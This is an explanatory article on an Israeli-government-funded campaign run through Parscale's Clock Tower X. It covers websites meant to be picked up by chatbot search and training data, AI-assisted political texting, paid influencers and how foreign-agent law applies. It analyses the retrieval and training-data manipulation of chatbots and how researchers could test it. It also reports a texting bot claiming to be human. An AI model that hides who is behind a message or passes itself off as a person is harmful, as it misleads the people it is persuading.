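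Drop Site tested whether chatbots could give information from the network's material without appearing to search for it. NoonPost reports that this pattern was strongest in Gemini and Copilot, with some signs of it in Perplexity and none in ChatGPT or Claude. But a chatbot can search without showing the user, and NoonPost acknowledges that the information may have come from such a search.

Copilot's result illustrates the problem. Microsoft has long built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. If Copilot and ChatGPT were still running on the same model in July, both should have had access to whatever that model had learned in training, so a hidden search by Copilot would explain the difference better than training would.

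The dates are another reason for doubt. Common Crawl started archiving the network only in early 2026, and companies usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model. Many of the models people were using in July were probably trained without those captures, though later models might be trained on them.

### Claims that the campaign is working

In April, Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from the sites in their responses, but it declined to provide data. Drop Site's results make this more believable, at least for a few questions on a few chatbots. They don't support the larger claim that chatbots now portray Israel more favorably.

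The team must have better data than any reporter. A website's server can log each visit from an AI company's crawler. NoonPost explains that OpenAI uses one crawler for pages that may appear in ChatGPT's search results and another for pages it may train on, so Clock Tower X could count the two separately. The logs would show how often each crawler visited, but not what OpenAI did with the pages. The team could also publish the answers in which it saw its sites cited, along with the number of questions it had to ask to get them. It may have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping this data private, but until it publishes some of it, its claim is only a contractor's favorable assessment of its own work.

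The campaign's critics have reached a similar conclusion. Disinformation experts reviewed Drop Site's chatbot queries and training-data analysis and judged that the plan was working. Drop Site takes this to mean that tens of millions of Americans are "increasingly likely to receive answers manipulated by Parscale".

That claim goes beyond what the tests show. The experts are right in one sense, because the sites did not exist before the contract and any citation is an increase from zero. But detecting a continuing increase would require asking the same questions at least twice, some months apart. "Manipulated" also implies that the answers would otherwise have been different, which nobody has tested.

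The low number of human visitors doesn't show whether the answers changed either, since people were never the main audience. Traffic puts a loose limit on how often users see links to the sites, because some of those users will click. If one in 100 does, a site with 300 visitors a month could have been linked in at most about 30,000 answers a month, even if every visitor came from a chatbot. If only one in 1,000 clicks, the limit rises to 300,000. Neither figure includes answers that used a page without linking to it.

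### Why a few searches settle so little

Finding no citations in a small test is weak evidence that citations are rare. Suppose a chatbot cites the sites in a share *p* of its answers to some kind of question. The chance that *n* separate searches all produce no citation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, researchers rule out any value of *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore

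*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Searches, none with a citation | Highest citation rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Axios ran only one search, so its test adds very little evidence about how often chatbots cite the sites. A chatbot that cited them in 95% of its answers would still leave them out of one in 20, and Axios could have happened to get that one. Nobody believes the rate is anywhere near 95%, but that is mainly because of what researchers know about how retrieval works.

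Low citation rates are hard to detect. If one answer in 200 contained a citation, a reporter who ran 30 searches would have an 86% chance of seeing none. The reporter would need about 600 searches for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Yet citations at that rate could still reach many people, because so many use chatbots.

If a chatbot cites the sites in 2% of its answers, someone who tries 50 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one citation to write about. Readers therefore need to know whether a published example was the first attempt or the fiftieth. The accounts of Drop Site's tests describe particular answers without giving a rate, so they show that chatbots cite the sites but not how often.

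The formula also assumes that the searches are independent and of the same kind. Asking one question 300 times gives a good estimate for that question but very little information about others. The rate for questions about joint missile projects could be high while the rate for questions about the causes of the war in Gaza is close to zero.

### A test that would settle it

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a larger test of the Parscale websites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested other countries' material more systematically. Working with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, NPR put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but NPR found more reason for caution with some of the AI summaries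 above search results. None of the published tests of Israel's sites seems to have covered those summaries.

Researchers running a proper test would first publish a fixed list of perhaps 100 questions, so that nobody could suspect them of keeping only the ones that worked. Some questions would be common, such as how the war in Gaza began, and others would be narrow ones on the sites' own subjects, such as what American companies gain from Israeli technology. People who had not read the sites should write the questions, because a question that borrows a page's wording is more likely to lead the chatbot to that page.

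The researchers would then ask each chatbot every question 30 times over several weeks, for a total of 3,000 answers per chatbot. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists timing, subscription tier, location and language among the things that affect chatbots' responses, so the researchers would have to keep these constant or vary them on purpose. They would also record which version of each chatbot they used.

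Academics have already run tests on this scale. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February on 2,100 factual questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. The study measured accuracy, but a study of the Parscale websites could use much the same method.

This would show how often chatbots cite the sites. To learn whether the sites change answers, the researchers would need to ask the same questions with the sites available and with them blocked, as NoonPost also recommends. Some AI companies, including Anthropic and Perplexity, let software developers exclude particular websites from a search. Other pages would then take the place of the Parscale websites, much as if Israel had never paid for the sites. But Siskind found that chatbots can behave differently through a developer connection.

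People would then rate the answers for accuracy and for how favorable they are to Israel, without knowing which version each came from. The raters should include supporters and critics of Israel, since the two groups may disagree about which answers are neutral.

A smaller effect takes more answers to detect. Suppose the raters use a five-point scale and the scores have a standard deviation of one point. For an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift, the researchers would need about 63 answers with the sites available and 63 with them blocked. For a shift of a tenth of a point, they would need about 1,570 of each.

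Averaging over all 100 questions would hide most real effects. If the sites influenced one answer in 200 and moved it by half a point, the overall average would move by 0.0025 points. The researchers should therefore use the first stage to find questions on which the sites often appear, then collect new answers to those questions for the comparison. They would also have to report how rare such questions were, or a large effect on a few obscure topics could be mistaken for a large effect on everything chatbots say about Israel.

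Blocking the sites affects only retrieval, so training data needs a separate test. The best test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the sites' pages and one without, but only the company that makes a leading chatbot could do this for its model, and it would be expensive. Outsiders could instead turn off web search and ask a chatbot about claims that appear only on the Parscale websites, then ask the same questions of an older model whose training data ends before October 2025, when the sites began publishing. If both models make the same claims, the newer one may not have learned them from Parscale's sites.

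## How did the campaign use text messages and paid influencers?

Parscale's team also texts Americans, and some of the texts link to the websites it built for chatbots. The evidence for the texting is strong, because recipients kept the messages and Clock Tower X disclosed its payments to SparkFire, the AI company that runs the texting. The claim that the campaign also paid influencers rests mostly on unnamed sources, and Parscale denies it.

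### How the texting works

The texts began in November 2025, about two weeks after "Allies for Peace", a YouTube channel created by Clock Tower X, posted its first video. The senders first said they were from "Partners in Peace", then switched to "Friends for Peace" in mid-December. The National Collegiate Honors Council, which has an unrelated programme called Partners in Peace, told Responsible Statecraft that it had received an influx of calls about the texts.

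It is unclear where the team gets its phone numbers. Megan Iorio, a privacy lawyer, told the magazine that the campaign could be buying lists from data brokers, companies that sort people into marketing categories. Many of the recipients the magazine found were sceptical of Israel. That may reflect the campaign's targeting, but sceptics are also more likely to complain to a magazine that is critical of Israel.

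The sender uses a name such as Emma, Sarah or John and starts by asking for an opinion. "We're gathering views on Israel today and would like to hear yours," John wrote to Jessica, the mother in Alabama. Later texts asked how peace talks with Iran would affect global security, according to Ynet's account of the Wall Street Journal investigation. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that in political texting generally, a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and AI takes over once someone replies (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

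The replies often restate what the person has just said, then add a question or a point in Israel's favor. Beth Surdut, a Jewish artist who got a text in June 2026, noticed that the replies kept repeating her own words. Iorio saw the same pattern in other conversations and thought the sender could be a fairly rudimentary bot or a person choosing from prepared messages. SparkFire says its staff are involved throughout and interact directly with recipients.

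When Surdut told the sender that she didn't think he was a real person, he tried to convince her that he was. She had no way of knowing whether software or an employee wrote that reply. If software wrote it, the campaign deceived her about whom she was talking to.

The sender may also offer a link. When Jessica said she got much of her news from X, John warned her about accounts pretending to be civilians in Gaza and sent an Allies for Peace video. The video described bombs, starvation and collapsed buildings as "all fabricated content". Satellite images show destruction across much of Gaza, and Israel publishes footage of its own strikes, although fake accounts and recycled pictures also exist. Another recipient got an edited clip from Joe Rogan's podcast, in which the British commentator Douglas Murray talked about weapons and tunnel entrances in Gaza's hospitals.

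Nate, a Californian, refused to answer until "Tom" told him where he got his information. Tom sent him to the Allyvia website. The campaign was using the site as a source for its other claims, and the team hopes chatbots will use it as a source too. But Drop Site found that the sites get few visitors, so either the texts mainly promoted the videos or hardly anyone clicked.

SparkFire also uses the replies in its main service, which it calls the "flywheel". AI analyses the conversation, and SparkFire stores the data and uses it to target further messages to the same person, The Intercept reported. For example, someone who complains about the cost of military aid might later get a text about American jobs that depend on Israeli orders.

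Parscale told the Journal that one goal was to find out what worries people most about Israel, respond to those worries and report the answers to the Israeli government. The texts are therefore a kind of opinion research as well as advertising. Some people reveal a lot in their replies, such as Chantel, a Christian sceptical of Israel, who told "Matt" how her father's experience as a veteran had shaped her views. Neither Parscale nor SparkFire has said publicly whether Israel receives individual replies or only summaries.

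### How many people it reached

The Journal reported that the campaign had sent millions of texts. Here & Now's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026), the introduction to a radio interview with one of the Journal's reporters, says that the texts had flooded millions of Americans' phones. These claims differ because one conversation can include dozens of messages. The number of people reached could be close to the number of texts if most people ignored them, but far lower if many replied.

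Responsible Statecraft documented dozens of text conversations, some in Spanish, with people in states including California, Florida, Texas and Wisconsin. The texts came from four numbers that sent messages over the internet rather than through a phone carrier. These conversations show that the operation was national but don't establish its size.

Friends for Peace doesn't appear to exist as a nonprofit or a company. When the Journal asked Parscale whether it was a real organisation, he asked what counted as one. In one conversation Responsible Statecraft reviewed, the sender did acknowledge the support of Clock Tower X "on behalf of the State of Israel". Most recipients the magazine contacted were confused about who was texting them.

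People in the texting business disagree about whether this is acceptable, even for ordinary candidates. Tom Carroll, who runs the AI texting company Convos, told Javaid that his product is like the best volunteer a campaign has ever had because it answers within 30 seconds in any language. Josh Justice, whose company Peerly sells texting software for human volunteers, thinks campaigns should tell voters immediately that they are talking to a bot. He added that such a notice defeats the purpose of texting, which was to connect voters with people. Justice has a commercial interest in human texting, but his point is especially relevant when the hidden sender is a government.

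### The 45% claim

SparkFire advertises a "conversion rate" of 45%. In marketing, a conversion is whatever action the client wants, such as clicking a link, signing a petition or answering a question. The Intercept took the figure to suggest that the conversations persuaded almost half of the recipients, but it doesn't say how SparkFire defines a conversion or whether the figure comes from the company's work for Israel.

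If the figure means 45% of everyone who got a text, it is very hard to believe. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another AI texting company, told Javaid that about 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, texting a million people would lead to 5,000 to 20,000 long conversations. Santalucia is also a vendor, but he has no obvious reason to understate his response rate.

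SparkFire could mean that 45% of the people who replied converted, which would be 2% to 5% of everyone contacted. That is possible if a conversion is something easy to do. That rate still wouldn't show that anyone changed their mind, because people who already like Israel may be more willing to continue a friendly conversation about it.

To check whether the texts persuade people, SparkFire would have to decide in advance what outcome to measure, divide its phone list in half at random, and text only one half. A few weeks later, a separate polling firm would ask people in both halves about Israel without mentioning the texts. The firm would need to include people who had ignored the messages or opted out, since an unwanted text may make some people like Israel less.

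If 5% of recipients reply and the conversation turns 45% of those from opponents of Israel into supporters, support would be 2.25 percentage points higher in the texted group than in the group that got no texts. Pollsters would need about 7,700 completed interviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 10% reply, they would need about 1,900 in each. A company with millions of contacts could run such a test, and SparkFire's clients have good reason to ask for one.

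### What independent experiments have found

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. These shifts are small, but large compared with the usual effect of political advertising.

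In a much bigger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. A conversation with an AI was roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than a message written by the same AI. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

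So SparkFire's basic idea is sound, because talking with an AI can change some people's views. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and knew they were talking to an AI. Most people who get a text from a stranger ignore it. If each of the 5,000 to 20,000 people who had long conversations moved four points towards Israel, the average shift across the million people texted would be only 0.02 to 0.08 points.

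Annoyance could cancel out even that effect. The top comment on the clip of Murray is "I got this from a scam text too." Surdut said she didn't want to talk with AI, even about a cause she believed in. Jessica Alter, whose group Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that overuse had ruined political texting and that AI was a poor way to rescue a channel people already hate.

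### Time's account of the influencers

Three people familiar with Parscale's work described to Time a network of firms that he oversees, owns or created. In private group chats, conservative influencers received suggested wording for posts on X, Instagram and TikTok, according to a passage that Common Dreams quotes. Their pay depended on how many people saw the posts and how many responded, for example by liking or sharing them.

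Paying by reach is common in online marketing, and it saves the client from paying for posts that nobody sees. It also rewards the posts that spread fastest, which are often angry ones. Giving influencers suggested wording has a drawback too, because followers and officials may notice when several people post the same thing. Ynet reported that a senior US official noticed nearly identical posts from several influencers after the ceasefire deal with Iran in June 2026. But influencers also copy one another and pick up talking points from advocacy groups, so similar posts don't prove that anyone paid for them.

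Ynet's summary of the Time article names only one influencer, Eyal Yakoby, who is known for his posts on X. He said he was paid to fight antisemitism online, and never to promote a view he didn't already hold. He called the arrangement "more like a collaboration" than representation by an agency. Ynet does not report who paid him, how much he received or which posts the money covered.

Yakoby's account is compatible with much of what Time's sources described. Someone can sincerely hold a view and still post about it more often, or at a more useful time, because they are paid. His followers might agree with his posts and still want to know about the payment. But work against antisemitism isn't necessarily work for Israel's foreign policy, and nothing he said links him to the posts about Iran.

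Parscale called it "ridiculous" to assume that every pro-Israel voice belonged to a coordinated campaign. He told Time that these people already supported both Trump and Israel, and that paying them to say so would be like paying the sun to rise. This is a fair objection to suspecting all pro-Israel conservatives, but it is less persuasive as evidence that nobody was paid, since campaigns often pay people who already agree with them, and Yakoby says he took money.

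Parscale also told the Journal that he had not hired influencers for Israel. Clock Tower X's May disclosure partly supports him, because none of the suppliers The Intercept found in it is known mainly for hiring influencers. But he is an investor in Influentable, a company that pays influencers for posts, and Time's sources were describing several firms, not just Clock Tower X. Copies of the group chats and payment records would show which account is right.

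The campaign aimed to reach young people, but there is little evidence that the named influencers have young audiences. Yakoby is young himself and was in his final year at the University of Pennsylvania when he sued it over antisemitism in December 2023. However, no published account of the campaign gives the ages of his followers. The other influencers in the network alleged by Time remain unnamed, so it is unclear how many there are or whether most of their followers are under 30.

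### The Esther Project

The widely repeated claim that Israel pays influencers $7,000 a post comes from the Esther Project, an Israeli programme separate from Parscale's campaign but paid for by the same source. It is run by Bridges Partners, a firm that the Israeli consultants Uri Steinberg and Yair Levi formed in Delaware in June 2025. Bridges Partners' *Short Form Registration Statement* (2025) lists its client as the "Government of Israel through Havas Media Group Germany".

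The evidence linking Parscale himself to the project is weak. The American Conservative's *Israel Pays Evangelicals with Trump Ties to Create Pro-Israel Content* reports that Matt Brown, an evangelist whose company received an early payment, has written a column for a magazine owned by Salem Media, but that doesn't show that Parscale was involved. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says its similarly named plan against antisemitism, Project Esther, is unconnected to the project.

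The influencer budget was up to $900,000 for June to November 2025. According to JTA's *Inside Israel’s ‘Esther Project’* (2025), it began with $60,000 for recruitment and planning, then $140,000 for a development phase in which five or six influencers would start posting. After that, up to $250,000 a month would cover influencers, production and agency costs, and a final $50,000 was for winding up and reporting. In total, 14 to 18 influencers were to take part.

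Responsible Statecraft calculated the price per post in an article that Truthout republished as *Influencers Are Being Paid $7K Per Post to Boost Pro-Israel Social Media*. After subtracting legal, banking, marketing and other costs, it estimated that $552,946 was left for the influencers between June and September. Bridges Partners expected 75 to 90 posts in that time, which works out to between $6,143 and $7,372 per post. Headline writers rounded this to $7,000.

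The division is correct, but the budget line covered "payments for influencers and production" without separating the two. *Can you get $7000 per propaganda post?*, an article in the British journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, assumed that Bridges Partners kept $50,000 a month for itself. That left at most $600,000 for 100 to 120 posts, or up to $6,000 each, and the article said production probably took at least half of that. It also raised the suspicion that many of the numbers in the order were invented.

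JTA's figures suggest a far lower price per post. JTA reports that each influencer was expected to produce 25 to 30 pieces of content a month. At that rate, 14 to 18 people would have produced between 1,050 and 1,620 posts in three months.

| Assumption | Money | Posts | Price per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the estimated money goes to influencers | $552,946 | 75 to 90 | $6,143 to $7,372 |
| The agency keeps $50,000 a month | $600,000 | 100 to 120 | $5,000 to $6,000 |
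| The same, with half spent on production | $300,000 | 100 to 120 | $2,500 to $3,000 |
| Every influencer posts 25 to 30 times a month | $552,946 | 1,050 to 1,620 | $341 to $527 |

The last row is probably wrong, because JTA seems to have applied a group target to each person. If the target for the whole group was 25 to 30 posts a month, it would produce 75 to 90 posts in three months and 100 to 120 in four, the same totals as in the other two calculations.

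A bigger problem is that all of these are planned amounts. JTA reported that Bridges Partners had received nearly $200,000. If that was all it had received by mid-September, it could not have paid influencers $552,946 by then. The $7,000 figure is best read as an upper estimate of what Israel budgeted for each post, including production, and no influencer is known to have received that amount as a fee.

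The payments reporters have traced are much smaller. In September 2025, Bridges Partners paid consulting fees of $7,880 to Brown's company and $2,000 to Mark Forrester, apparently an official of a large Pentecostal denomination. Candor Marketing, a South Carolina firm owned by an evangelical couple, got $2,000 in advance for "future content generation". Brown has a million followers on Facebook, but The American Conservative could not establish whether he was paid to post anything.

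The 14 to 18 influencers also remain unnamed. Cleveland-Stout found in *Groups demand Israeli influencers register as foreign agents* that none had publicly acknowledged the work after five months. Some readers assumed they were the influencers who met Netanyahu in New York in September 2025. JTA had covered the project and the meeting in one article. It later removed a photograph and said it had not meant to imply that the influencers at the meeting had been paid.

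### Other influencers and two celebrities

Israel has paid other people with online followings, though the records don't show that it bought particular posts. Yoav Davis founded the Instagram page @Jews_of_NY, which has 193,000 followers, and runs a marketing company with an Israeli contract. Ynet reports that the work includes calls with an "influencer management team". Davis Media (2025), apparently his company, also named Israel as its client through Havas. In June 2026, Davis praised Israel as safe for LGBTQ people in a video from the Jerusalem Pride Parade, but didn't disclose whether Israel had paid for the trip or the post.

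In 2025, an Israeli contractor paid $4,500 for "strategic marketing promotion" to a company owned by Stefanie and Caleb Rouse, evangelical influencers who post about faith and marriage. Neither Davis nor the Rouses answered the Journal's questions.

Show Faith by Works, the firm Israel hired to reach Christians, listed the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball player Steph Curry as examples of ideal spokespeople. Pratt's representative told the Journal that nobody had contacted him, and Curry's did not respond. The firm's founder, Chad Schnittger, said it had since changed direction and put most of the budget into a mobile museum.

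## What does US law require of the campaign and its influencers?

US law lets a foreign government pay for almost any message to Americans, accurate or not, as long as the people who spread it disclose whom they work for. Clock Tower X has registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), files copies of its articles and labels its websites. But the label can easily disappear when a chatbot restates a page, and it is unclear how FARA applies when that happens. Whether paid influencers have to register is also disputed.

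### Who counts as an agent

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 so that Americans could judge foreign-backed messages knowing who was behind them. An agent is someone who works for a foreign principal, or for a person or company that a foreign principal largely finances, or who carries out the instructions or requests of either. The Act applies if the agent does political or publicity work in the United States, raises or hands out money there, or represents the principal before American officials.

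Under FARA, political work includes anything a person expects or intends to sway officials or the public on US policy or on a foreign government's interests. The Justice Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Administration and Enforcement of Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, as Amended*, treat an effort to keep a policy the same as an effort to change one. Parscale's defense that his articles match longstanding US policy therefore makes no difference under the Act. The Act also covers publicity work that isn't political, so it applies to Innovascope's articles about Israeli technology as well as Allyvia's arguments for the alliance.

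FARA exempts diplomats, lawyers in court cases, humanitarian fundraisers and people engaged in ordinary trade. It also exempts religious, academic and artistic work, unless the person does political work for the foreign principal. Evangelical influencers therefore could not rely on the religious exemption if their paid posts promoted Israel's policies.

One exemption that seems suited to a country like Israel is currently unavailable, because the president must first officially name the country and none has this status, according to the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in July 2026. The exemption covers agents of a government whose defence the president considers vital to that of the United States, if their work serves both governments' policies, they believe what they publish and they disclose whom they represent.

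Unlike Clock Tower X, Salem Media may be exempt from FARA. The law exempts American news organisations that do genuine journalism, even if they sell advertising to a foreign government. However, an organisation loses this exemption if a registered agent determines any of its policies, and Parscale is Salem's chief strategy officer. Even without the exemption, Salem would be an agent only if it acted at Israel's request or under its direction.

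### What Clock Tower X has to file

| Duty | Deadline | What Clock Tower X did |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Within ten days of becoming an agent, and before starting work | Registered on 18 September 2025, ten days after the reported signing |
| Report changes to the contract | Within ten days | Filed the June 2026 schedule five days after its date, though it covers work from April |
| Report money and activities | Every six months, within 30 days of the period's end | Filed a report on 18 May 2026 |
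| File copies of campaign material | Within 48 hours of first sending it out | Files copies regularly, but the public list omits publication dates |
| Label the material | When sending it out | Puts a label on its websites, usually at the bottom |

The six-month report seems to have been late. The first six months after registration ended on 18 March, so under the Act's wording the report was due by 17 April. The U.S. Department of Justice lists it a month after that. The department can grant extensions and may have done so here. The delay mattered because the report apparently revealed the $15 million from Havas.

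The June filing met the ten-day deadline if the new terms took effect on the date Havas gave. If the two companies agreed on the higher rate in April, even orally, Clock Tower X should have reported it then.

The Act also requires a "comprehensive statement" of how the agent will carry out the contract. Clock Tower X gave only a few words in June, which is well short of that, although the original contract is much more detailed. The department warns that accepting a filing doesn't mean it has approved the contents.

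FARA does not regulate what agents say in their material, so the article claiming that most of Gaza's journalists had terrorist links is not a violation, however weak its evidence. Willfully lying in a FARA filing carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, compared with six months and $5,000 for leaving off a label.

### How the label gets lost

The label must name the agent and the foreign principal, and state that the Justice Department has more information. Clock Tower X's *Anti-Israel Activism, Chinese Influence, and the Fight Over America's AI Infrastructure* (2026) names the State of Israel, which is more helpful than naming Havas, the foreign principal listed in the firm's June filing. The Washington Examiner found such a label on all eleven sites it reviewed.

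It is less clear whether the label is in the right place. Congress required it to be "conspicuous". The department's rules require agents to put it at the beginning of printed material, but other material only has to be "accompanied" by it. The rules date from 1967 and don't specify which requirement applies to a web page. Clock Tower X can argue that a line at the bottom accompanies the article. A critic could reply that a notice below the copyright line isn't conspicuous, since many readers never get that far.

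Chatbots make the disclosure label even less likely to be seen. Suppose someone asks whether the alliance with Israel creates American jobs, and the chatbot paraphrases a paragraph from an Allyvia article. The answer may link to allyvia.org, but neither that name nor the paragraph mentions the Israeli government. As The Intercept pointed out, the user would have to ask for sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to learn who paid for it. Few users are likely to do all of that. Some chatbots have identified Israel's role in a test, but the test asked about Paxpoint by name.

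FARA forbids an agent to send out unlabelled material or cause someone else to do so. One could argue that Clock Tower X causes the chatbot's answer, because the firm promised results "on GPT conversations" in its first contract. The counterargument is that the firm labelled its page and had no control over the new text the chatbot then wrote. This counterargument seems stronger when the chatbot paraphrases than when it reproduces long passages word for word, which is closer to distributing the original article.

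### Does the law reach AI companies?

An AI company whose chatbot happens to find a Parscale website is not acting at Israel's request, so it is hard to see how FARA could make the company an agent. Selling Israel special help would be different. In 2023 the Justice Department issued an advisory opinion, a letter telling a particular company how the department would apply the law. According to *New Advisory Opinion Extends FARA to Online Networks and Service Providers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the opinion could require an online platform to register if it gives a foreign government tailored support to raise that government's public profile. Covington, another law firm, found little practical guidance in the opinion, according to its *DOJ Releases New FARA Advisory Opinions Affecting Digital Media Platforms* (2023).

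By that reasoning, an AI company might have to register if Israel paid it to make certain pages appear more often in answers. Nothing suggests that any company has made such a deal. Market Brew faces more legal risk because it worked on the websites for Israel's contractor. Its duty to register would depend on whether its work counts as publicity or only as technical support.

### New rules for online labels

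In January 2025, the Justice Department proposed replacing its labelling rules. An agent with its own website would have to put an easily readable label on the home page, the "about" page and every post. The label would include the foreign principal's country, the agent's registration number and a link to the agent's filings. The proposal generally requires labels at the beginning of the material, but its paragraph on agents' own websites doesn't repeat that requirement, so Clock Tower X might still be able to leave its label at the bottom of each article.

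The proposal then stalled for a year and a half. In August 2026, less than a week after Todd Blanche became attorney general, the department announced that it was considering a final version with "many, but not all" of the changes. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), the department promised clearer rules for labelling digital media but set no date. FARA.us' *Final Rules Finally* cautions that the department had not committed to adopting a final rule.

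The proposed rules would help people who visit the websites but do little for people who use chatbots. The draft's labelling section covers films, broadcasts, websites and social media posts, but does not mention software that summarises web pages. A better rule for chatbot users would require the agent to name the foreign government in the title and the text, for example "Israel's government argues that...". A chatbot would then probably receive those words, though it could still leave them out of its answer.

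Congress could also change the Act. Going by the list of versions in FARA.us' *Statute, Rules, and Other Authority*, it last did so in 2007, long before chatbots were a concern. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Todd Young have proposed labels on agents' social media accounts, an idea that one group recommended to the Justice Department during the department's review. Chatbot users would not see those labels either.

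### Must the influencers register?

As written, FARA gives strong grounds for requiring the influencers to register. Working for a contractor doesn't exempt them, because the law covers people who act at the request of a company that a foreign government largely finances. Posting on social media to promote that government's interests counts as publicity work under the law.

The rules also require a registered firm's employees and agents to file a brief personal registration, called a "short form", unless they do only clerical work or don't work directly on the campaign. A part-time graphic designer at Clock Tower X filed one in July 2026. It is hard to explain why a designer would have to register but someone who posts Israel's suggested wording to a large audience would not.

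Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and the Quincy Institute made this argument in *FARA Complaint Alleges U.S-Based Social Media Influencers Are Acting as Agents*, a complaint to the Justice Department. The complaint covers the 14 to 18 influencers in the Esther Project, not anyone working for Parscale. The groups asked the department to make Bridges Partners disclose the influencers' names, addresses and contracts. The department keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence doesn't show that it ignored the complaint.

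The best argument against registration is that taking money isn't the same as taking direction. According to FARA.us' *DOJ Provides Guidance on “Scope of Agency” under FARA*, courts have borrowed from the general law of agency and looked at signs such as contract language, reporting lines and payments. Suppose one influencer gets a flat fee to continue her existing work against antisemitism, with no instructions and no one checking her posts, while another receives a message on Monday, must post it by Wednesday and earns more if more people see it. The second is much more clearly an agent, even if he rewrites the message and believes every word, since sincerity is not a defence under FARA.

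Yakoby's description of a "collaboration" could fit either case. Whether he had to register depends on what the people paying him asked for, which is not public.

Covington's *FARA* (2026) points out that the Act's wording is so broad that it could cover some routine work by charities, universities and think tanks. That is a good reason not to read it too literally. If any request from a foreign-funded group made someone an agent, an activist who shared a post at a friend's suggestion might have to register. Payment and detailed instructions are sensible places to draw the line, even though the Act does not require payment.

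Some influencers may not know where their money comes from. Responsible Statecraft compares the Israeli project with Tenet Media, a Tennessee company through which employees of the Russian broadcaster RT secretly funded well-known American commentators. The Justice Department indicted two RT employees in September 2024. The commentators said they had not known about the Russian money. Ignorance is a good defence against a criminal charge, because prosecutors must prove that a violation was willful. It helps less in a civil case, where the department can ask a court to order someone to comply. An influencer can't still claim ignorance after learning from a newspaper that Israel is paying.

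FARA specialists told Responsible Statecraft that the influencers must also disclose Israel's payment, either in each post or on their profiles. The proposed rules would require a label on every post, or an image of the label where there isn't enough space.

Registration as a foreign agent doesn't show whether the agent wrote a particular post or article for the client. David Sable, vice-chairman of Stagwell, registered as an agent of Israel and wrote two blog posts about the country for The Times of Israel. Neither post disclosed his registration, according to Responsible Statecraft. The posts needed a label if he wrote them for his client, but not if they were his private opinions.

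### Payment by results

Paying influencers by reach could also violate FARA, which prohibits contracts that make an agent's pay depend on the success of political work. Time's sources described payments that rose with the number of people who saw or responded to a post. Israel could argue that these payments are based on distribution, not political success, much as a newspaper with more readers charges more for an advertisement. A bonus for changing people's opinion of Israel would be much harder to defend.

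Clock Tower X's own contract comes closer to that limit because Israel judges the firm's work by "sentiment movement". But the known payments are fixed monthly sums, and Israel can evaluate the firm's results without making payment depend on them.

### Who has filed

Between 18 May and 2 August 2026, eight people filed short forms under Clock Tower X's FARA registration number. None is an influencer reporters have linked to the campaign, though others filed earlier. The eight include Abigail Ronson, whom Drop Site later linked to the Senate campaign of Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican. Drop Site also linked Jesse Stokes, another filer, to the Rogers campaign, according to EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers*, published the day before the November election. FARA does not bar agents from working on American campaigns, but the short form includes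 a question about their political donations.

The missing names could mean that Parscale hired no influencers for Israel, as he maintains, or that influencers worked through another firm or failed to register. It is also unclear whether SparkFire's staff have filed. Under the rules, a subcontractor's employees must file short forms if they work directly on the campaign, and SparkFire has said that its staff interact with the people it texts.

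### Paid endorsements and text messages

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects influencers to disclose clearly when someone has paid them. But its endorsement guides apply to products, which include services, brands and companies. They would clearly cover a paid post recommending a hotel in Tel Aviv, though probably not one criticising a ceasefire with Iran. The Justice Department considered other agencies' labelling rules when it drafted its own and found none it could adopt in full.

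Texting law has a similar gap. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts texts sent by automatic dialling systems to people who haven't agreed to receive them. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited this restriction to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. It usually doesn't cover software that texts a list of known numbers, and the sender faces even less legal risk if a person sends the first message.

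FARA applies to the texts. Agents have to file only material that is suitable or intended for at least two people, but the Justice Department says they must label even material for a single reader. An AI reply written for one person in Alabama might therefore need a label but never appear in the public file. Researchers could read every document Clock Tower X has filed and still miss most of what SparkFire's software sent to Americans.

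It is also unsettled whether one label at the start of a conversation is enough. The proposed rules would count a "telephonic message" as a broadcast, which needs a label at the beginning and the end, but they don't specify whether that term includes texts.

### Enforcement since February 2025

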